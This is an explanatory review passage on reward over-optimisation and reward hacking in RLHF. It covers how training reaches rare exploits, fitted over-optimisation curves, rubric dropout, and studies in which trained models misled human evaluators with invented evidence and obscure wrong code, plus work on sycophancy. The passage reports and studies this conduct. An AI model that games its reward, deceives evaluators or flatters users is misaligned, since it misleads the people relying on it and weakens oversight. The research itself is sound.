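| Features of the best and mediocre answers | Best answer's logit | Mediocre answer's logit | Result with correct scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
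| Unrelated | +0.11 | +0.40 | Stalls on the mediocre answer |
| Opposed | −0.31 | +0.35 | Stalls more severely |
| Similar | +0.54 | +0.45 | Reaches the best answer |

The proof for unrelated features assumes that the mediocre answer starts with nearly 90% of the probability. In the simulations, stalling also happens when it starts with 50%.

When the features of the mediocre and best answers are opposed, reinforcing the mediocre answer makes the best one less likely. Shang and colleagues proved that some starting policies then never reach the best answer. When the features are similar enough, reinforcing the mediocre answer makes the best one more likely, and underrating the mediocre answer can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one. The same error can therefore help or harm training, depending on how the policy represents the answers.

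Another experiment tested the idea on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO. Each prompt carried two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When the model started out noticeably better at one constraint, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the model started out about equally good at both, either reward tended to work.

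In some cases with a large initial difference, however, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed under the all-or-nothing reward. Partial credit also helped greatly in the code-generation experiment with a program verifier. The theory identifies a real risk, but starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward will work better.

### How training reaches rare exploits

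If errors on improbable answers hardly matter, it seems odd that reward hacking often involves behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows. Part of the explanation is that improbable answers are harmless only for a limited time. With feature vectors of length 1, a largest error of 1 and a tolerance ε of 1%, the bound allows these starting probabilities:

| Training time T | Largest starting probability with a guarantee |
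| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 in 7,400 |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 24 billion |

These times are short. Rewards in this setting lie between −1 and 1, so up to T = 1 each logit can move by at most 2, and the odds between two answers can change by a factor of at most 55.

With longer training, an exploit can take over. The proof about beneficial errors depends only on the scores used in training, so it also applies when the top-scoring answer is an exploit. If all other answers score equally low, the exploit takes over in a time at most proportional to 1/p. If a good answer is common and scores fairly well, it takes the place of the mediocre answer and delays the exploit, as A delayed C in the example.

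An actual PPO run learns from sampled answers, so its length also limits which blind spots it can find. In the two million answers that Ziegler and colleagues generated during PPO, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer would turn up about twice, but one with a one-in-a-billion chance probably wouldn't turn up at all. The relevant probability is that of the whole blind spot, since any particular long answer is extremely improbable, but answers containing an invented source may be fairly common as a group.

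An exploit can gain probability faster when it shares features with common answers. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a billion, a common answer has a probability of 20%, and both have an advantage of 0.3. If the inner product of their features is 0.5, the common answer raises the exploit's logit by 0.03 per unit of time, about 100 million times the exploit's own effect. The exploit gains probability if its logit rises faster than the policy's average logit. This follows from the equation for the simple policy with fixed features. Language models' features change during training, and it is a conjecture that their exploits share enough features with common, high-scoring answers for this to happen.

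Training can reinforce a trick on every prompt where it works. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward. In the model, such reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate if the training is more diverse. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This supports the idea that breadth can make up for rarity, but only under the model's assumptions. Shang and colleagues analysed a single prompt, so their proofs don't cover this effect.

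Training can also reach a rare exploit through intermediate answers that already score well. Suppose the lengths of a policy's answers are normally distributed with an average of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 30. About 7 answers in a million then have at least 230 tokens. If the reward model gives longer answers higher scores, PPO can reinforce answers of 130 tokens, then 160, before the policy has produced any of 230. If the standard deviation stays at 30, about 1 answer in 100 has at least 230 tokens once the average reaches 160, and about 1 in 11 once it reaches 190. The average answer length of Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy rose from 100 tokens to 230, which fits this account.

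An exploit without such a path is much harder to reach. In the earlier example, a harmful answer had a cat emoji in place of every space. If an answer with three emojis scores no better than one with none, the reward doesn't push the policy towards that exploit. A high-scoring intermediate answer doesn't always help either, because the policy may stall there if the answer's features are unrelated or opposed to those of the exploit. Most exploits seen in practice plausibly had a gradual path, since small exaggerations often score a little better, but no theorem establishes this.

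### Comparison with adversarial attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, often through changes too small for a person to notice. PPO can find errors in a reward model in a similar way, by repeatedly changing what the model has to judge. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the policy in RLHF as an adversary. They propose choosing the reward model that solves

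minimise over reward models: the maximum over policies of | average true reward − average score |

Their main subject is a related problem, in which a policy trained in a learned simulator exploits the simulator's mistakes. For four simulated control tasks, they trained policies entirely inside learned simulators. With simulators fitted by a standard method, the policies failed on three of the four original tasks. The experiments included no language models, and the results don't show how much of the failure came from exploitation and how much from a poor simulator.

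PPO is a weaker adversary than the one in this formula, because it maximises the score rather than the error. Suppose the three-answer example also had an answer D, with a true quality of 0 and a score of 0.50. The reward model would overrate D by 0.50 and C by only 0.24. An adversary maximising the error would therefore choose D, but PPO would end up favouring C because it has the higher score.

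PPO also has less information than many attackers. An attacker with full access to a classifier can calculate how each small change to the input affects the output. PPO receives only the score of each finished answer, so it is more like an attacker who can submit inputs and read the results. PPO makes up for the missing information by trying a very large number of answers.

The limits on the search also differ. An attack on an image classifier usually allows only small changes to a given image, so that the correct label stays the same. A KL penalty limits how much more probable the policy can make an answer, but not how much that answer can differ from earlier ones, so a new answer's true quality can be completely different.

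Finally, an attacker usually works on one input at a time, whereas PPO changes parameters that affect every prompt. PPO will tend to miss an isolated error, but it can train the policy to exploit a repeatable one regularly. A successful attack on a reward model therefore doesn't show that PPO would find the same error. For instance, the high-scoring strings that Kwa and colleagues found with an attack optimiser would have raised a policy's average score very little relative to the KL divergence needed to produce them.

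In a training run of limited length, a policy may not exploit all of a reward model's inaccuracies. It may never sample the answers that trigger some errors, and other errors may not raise the score enough to matter or may not be reachable through a series of progressively higher-scoring answers. Dann and colleagues' claim that a policy will "inevitably" find and exploit these inaccuracies is therefore too strong for such a run.

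## Measurements of over-optimisation against learned rewards

To find out how far a policy can be optimised against a particular reward model before true reward falls, researchers have optimised policies to different degrees and asked people, or a stronger model, to judge the results. Theory can describe which errors a policy might exploit, but not the point at which true reward starts to fall.

### Summaries judged by people

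Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against the same reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with ones written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and the gap grew until higher scores went with worse summaries.

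The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. All the machine-written summaries in those comparisons came from supervised models or from policies within 3.2 nats of a supervised model. One of the over-optimised policies ended up 250 nats from its starting model. The study's final policies, which trained against later reward models and beat the human-written summaries, were only 14 and 18 nats from their starting models.

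The summaries at 250 nats still convey the rough gist of each post, but in a bizarre style. The summary of a post about a man who wants to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent follow the same template, in which somebody acts "stubbornly", this is "negatively effecting" something, and the writer begs for help.

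Tests of the final reward models suggest where the begging may have come from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't normally ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question 66% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it only about a quarter of the time. The over-optimised policy had been trained against an earlier reward model of the smaller size, so it plausibly exploited the same blind spot, though the researchers didn't test this.

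Hand-written scores can fail in the same way. ROUGE, a standard formula, grades a summary by how much wording it shares with a reference. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to maximise ROUGE, with n up to 2,048, human ratings peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from a supervised model, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, for pairs from a policy trained on human feedback. The reward models still matched them on 62% of the latter pairs.

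### Gao and colleagues' measurements

To trace whole curves, Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model and optimised against proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They also trained two smaller proxies, but these were barely better than chance, so they left them out.)

Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and some used one with 6 billion. The researchers first trained both on InstructGPT's human demonstrations, then optimised them with PPO or with best-of-n for n up to 60,000. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, so only PPO's own limits on each update slowed the policy's drift. They shifted all scores so the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

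Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. That is the pattern for averages over many questions, and a single question can be much more erratic. The table follows the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as best-of-n chose among more and more answers, using a proxy with 12 million parameters:

| Number of samples n | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
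| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that won't stay full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten samples were enough to find the right answer. More samples then replaced it with wrong answers that the proxy rated far higher.

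### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

PPO: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

The positive coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. A larger α means a faster rise, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall.

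The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new results well. The PPO formula has weaker support because they chose it after seeing the runs. It also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. Alternatives with a finite slope either predicted later results less well or needed an extra coefficient.

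The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β)

The gold score returns to its starting level at d = α/β. This is twice the distance at which the score peaks, so the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

For PPO, the derivative is α − β·log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and therefore

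d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β·exp(α/β − 1)

The gold score returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the distance at the peak. The KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for PPO. These are invented values, not Gao and colleagues' estimates. They give the following gold scores:

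| KL (nats) | d | Best-of-n | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | 7.4 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | 1.39 |
| 403 | 20.1 | out of reach | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at about 150 samples per prompt. Reaching 16 nats, where the whole gain has disappeared, would take about 24 million.

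The example matches the experiments in one respect, since PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Without a penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and some of that divergence may affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing how much the two methods have optimised.

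The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. PPO at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but then reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy scores were harder to model. They grew roughly in proportion to d at high KL, but no simple formula predicted them well.

### Reward-model size, data and policy size

With the policy and the data held fixed, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In PPO, a single value of α fit every reward model, and only β fell as the reward models grew.

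A small change in β can greatly change where PPO's gold score peaks, because β appears inside an exponential. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 to 403 nats and roughly doubles the gold score there, from 1.48 to 3.01. A developer who misjudged β slightly could therefore stop training far too early or far too late.

Training the reward model on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, although the coefficients followed less regular trends. Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of data, and Aouad and colleagues set out to find one.

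Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A model that always gives both answers equal odds has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686. Four passes brought it to 0.684 but didn't improve the gold score after optimisation. A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought the loss to 0.655 and substantially improved the gold score. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to do clearly better than chance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be an artefact of their set-up.

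Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation, although a larger policy might be expected to find a reward model's errors sooner. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. One hypothesis in the paper is that a larger policy is better at imitating the human demonstrations but not at searching for high scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, so it is weak evidence about policies that can reason about their grader.

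### What α and β might mean

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories of Goodhart's law. The proxy score is roughly linear in d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart, the effect of independent noise. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. On this reading, β falls with reward-model size because larger reward models judge unfamiliar answers better.

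In the simple model with normally distributed quality and noise, the gain is at most ρ√(2K), where ρ is the correlation between score and true reward. Since d = √K, this limit equals √2·ρ·d, so the invented α of 1 for best-of-n would correspond to a correlation of about 0.71.

Interpreting α as a measure of noise is plausible, but the experiments didn't test this separately. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that α could also be affected by a correlation that breaks when the policy acts on it, such as the one between length and quality. The PPO formula has a further problem because it contains log d. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats changes α by an amount that depends on β, so α can't be a clean measure of noise. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem.

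### Methods without a separate reward model

Gao and colleagues mention seeing similar-looking curves on WebGPT, a question-answering task. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied a less similar case, methods that fit the policy directly to human comparisons.

The best known of these methods is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the score:

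r(x, y) = λ · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + λ · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Putting this expression into the reward model's loss gives a loss that contains only the policy's probabilities. Minimising it raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The policy therefore also serves as a reward model, and training doesn't need PPO.

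Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. For each they tried seven values of λ. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved further from the reference, its win rate typically rose and then fell. With weak penalties, most 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

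The smallest model moved furthest from its reference and deteriorated almost immediately. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimisation. Correcting for length improved the win rate at equal length but didn't remove the decline, so a preference for long summaries doesn't fully explain it.

Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. Win rates under these methods therefore also rise and then fall, but the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

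The cause may also be different, because DPO, unlike PPO, never samples from the policy during training and so can't search for blind spots in the same way. Its weakness is that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely answers, and one labeller preferred A to B while another preferred B to A. The loss is smallest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely, whether it gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and the other 98% to C, which nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a small artificial task with a single comparison, where all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

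### Rubrics graded by a language model

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether replacing the trained reward model with a language model that grades answers against a rubric avoids over-optimisation. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o mini decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

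Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on questions from other benchmarks, whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The training judge and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded these answers. The gold judge cost about 20 times as much per token, so it couldn't grade every answer in training.

On the medical questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score and training judge's score first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

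When the two judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient. At step 600 on the scientific questions, the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected 43.4% of the criteria, while the reverse happened for only 0.1%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Many training rubrics included generic criteria such as "well-organized", so the same template could earn points on many prompts.

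Yang and colleagues' remedy, rubric dropout, leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a prompt face the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, and tests always use the full one. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, leaving out about half the criteria had these effects:

| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
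| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Average gap between judges (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Average reward on training questions | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score on the medical questions, but in both subjects it slowed the later decline without preventing it. On science, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In the medical runs, leaving out 60% of the criteria was worse than using all of them, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than the plain rubric, with an average gold score of 27.0%.

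Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the average gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and model size.

It is less clear why dropout works. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout changes an answer's expected advantage only by a constant factor. It also adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion. This noise might slow the learning of narrow tricks, but Yang and colleagues offer that explanation only as an intuition. Nearly every setting had just one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

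### Images and rule-based rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same divergence in models that take both images and text. Given an image and a question, the model had to answer if the request was harmless and refuse if it was risky. The rewards were mostly hand-written rules, so the study tests learned rewards only indirectly. Qwen3-VL, a 235-billion-parameter model, judged the results.

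The crudest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. With this reward, a 2-billion-parameter policy's score rose throughout training, while the quality of its answers fell by an average of 0.98 points on a 10-point scale. The judge classified 42.6% of its answers as reward hacking, and 48.1% of its answers to ambiguous requests, where the right decision was less clear.

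Larger policies exploited the rule less often, but they still did so. At 32 billion parameters, the judge classified only 18.3% of answers as hacking but rated 54.9% of all answers worse than the model's answers before reinforcement learning. A reward that also checked for keywords from a reference answer improved average quality at all four model sizes and reduced hacking at 32 billion parameters to 11.9%. Even then, 26.4% of answers became worse, despite the higher average.

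Adding another check doesn't necessarily reduce hacking. When Yao and colleagues also rewarded answers for mentioning visual evidence, again by matching keywords, hacking rose by 2 to 3 points at every size. The policy could earn the extra reward by naming objects without using the image properly.

These results show that an exploitable rule can make reinforcement learning harmful on average. The researchers deliberately made the crudest reward exploitable, so the results don't measure how often learned reward models contain flaws of similar size.

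### Gold models and human judgement

All these experiments except Stiennon and colleagues' use a model to measure quality, and that model can be wrong. If the proxy and this gold model overrate the same answers, a policy that learns to produce those answers raises both scores, and the experiment won't detect the damage. If the gold model underrates unusual but good answers, the experiment will show damage that didn't happen.

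Gao and colleagues concede that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to transfer to human judges. Their gold model also makes obvious mistakes, such as rating "pothole" above "sponge" as the answer to a riddle about holes and water.

One defence of gold models is that they are usually much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers choose this size difference to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The smaller proxy can then make errors that the gold model doesn't, but the two models can still share errors.

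Judges from different developers are probably more independent of each other. Yang and colleagues used a training judge from OpenAI and a gold judge from Anthropic. They point out that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole gold curve up or down, so it couldn't make that curve fall while the other curve rose. However, a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could do so. Late in training without dropout, every answer to the scientific questions reached the length limit, which is a sign of decline that can be measured without a judge.

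Human labels are also noisier than a gold model's, and this noise may contribute to over-optimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human feedback with language models, trained reward models on simulated preferences and used best-of-n against them. Without added noise, win rates kept rising as n increased. When 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels were reversed, 25% was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation with noise-free labels, so noise isn't necessary for it, but an experiment with perfectly consistent labels could still understate the problem.

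The most direct way to answer the objection is to collect new human judgements. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluators compared policies from different points in training. Ordinary PPO had improved the policy by step 79, but by step 158 the policy's quality had declined severely, even though the proxy reward had kept rising. Together with Stiennon and colleagues' result, this makes it unlikely that the decline is only an artefact of gold models. However, the test covered just two checkpoints after the start, so it can't establish where quality peaked or whether human judgements follow Gao and colleagues' formulas.

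## When the reward model copies the mistakes of human raters

A reward model that perfectly predicts human raters' choices also predicts their mistakes. If raters like an answer that is subtly wrong, the reward model scores it highly, and PPO makes such answers more common.

### Two gaps

An answer's score can differ from its true reward because the reward model misjudges the raters or because the raters misjudge the answer. On a common scale,

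score − true reward = (score − raters' verdict) + (raters' verdict − true reward)

Suppose an answer cites an invented statistic and its true quality is 0.5. Raters who don't check the statistic score the answer at 2.0, and the reward model scores it at 2.1. More comparisons from the same raters can remove only the 0.1 gap between the reward model and the raters, leaving the raters' own error of 1.5.

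Experiments with a gold reward model and tests on held-out comparisons measure only how much the trained reward model disagrees with the raters. If raters prefer an answer that contains an invented statistic, a reward model that marks the answer down for it will disagree with them, and its measured accuracy will fall.

Reward models can account for careless raters. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the influence of any one surprising choice. This assumption doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake about the same kind of answer.

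### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which the raters, watching a flat video, mistook for a grasp.

Christiano and colleagues found that sending raters fresh clips of the policy's behaviour throughout training stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But fresh clips can't correct a trick that also fools the raters. The raters typically spent only 3 to 5 seconds on a comparison, but a slower rater might have made the same mistake, because depth was hard to judge from the video. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The post gives no figures for how often the trick worked before or after the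 change.

### Wrong answers that convince people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with human evaluators on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all native English speakers, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

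Both tasks have an independent standard of correctness. The correct answer to a reading question is the consensus of three to five people who had no time limit. A correct program must pass every test for its problem, and there are 34 tests per problem on average.

The researchers used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

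| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming, two easy tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in human approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last row compares only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since they used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training).

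Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the slips evaluators look for first. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

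As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. These policies became more accurate, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the other rewards. The larger increases therefore probably came from flaws in those rewards rather than from PPO itself.

The programming result is good evidence of a gap between raters' judgments and the truth. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers chose two easy tests as the reward. That reward predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one evaluator and another was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

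The reading result is harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues' summary of the training data lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, but not the passage. Some of the policy's arguments quote the passage, so the summary may be incomplete. But if the reward model didn't receive the passage, it could score an argument only on how it sounded, and part of the failure came from a difference between the reward model and the human raters.

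### Whether preference data rewards agreement

Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with or flattering users when they are wrong. One common explanation is that raters reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested this on 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Still, no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

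Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive, sycophantic answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose the sycophantic answer, it was probably because they couldn't always tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. Flattery can't explain those choices, because the misconceptions weren't the raters' own.

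Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model grade both the validity of the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. They compared HH-RLHF with votes from Chatbot Arena and with Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The margins in the table are the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

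| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Margin, all claims (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Margin, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Where they differed, much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims.

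*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) conjectures that sycophancy is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the prompt's misconception. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own prompts, and the Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with the conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

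Unbiased raters might not prevent sycophancy either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters can have good reasons to reward agreement, but the reward model can wrongly learn from their ratings that agreement is good in general.

The evidence for rater bias is stronger on personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice in three preference datasets and found that preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

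In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality but were 10% less willing to repair the conflict. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to give higher scores to the answers that made people less willing to reconcile.

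### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira and colleagues worked out how a bias among raters affects a reward model that has unlimited data and copies the raters perfectly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. If raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 60% of the time, the agreeing answer scores log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher.

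The formula for the ideal policy amplifies this small difference, especially when the penalty is weak. If the reference policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, the ideal policy agrees 36% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 94% of the time at λ = 0.1, even though only a small majority of raters favored agreement.

A majority preference for agreement doesn't always make optimisation increase sycophancy, because the reward model's scores depend on log-odds. Suppose raters compare an agreeing answer with each of ten corrections. They choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time over nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time over the tenth, which is excellent. They then choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet it scores on average 0.09 points lower than correction, so light optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

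Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more frequent as n grew, while on the rest sycophancy became less frequent. The experiment doesn't establish whether the preference for agreement came from the raters or from the reward models' own errors.

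Optimisation can therefore increase sycophancy on some prompts while reducing it on others. Sharma and colleagues also found that, with Claude 2's reward model, reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy while best-of-n reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so the raters' choices used for that training can't be its only source.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

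On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began rolling back the update on 28 April.

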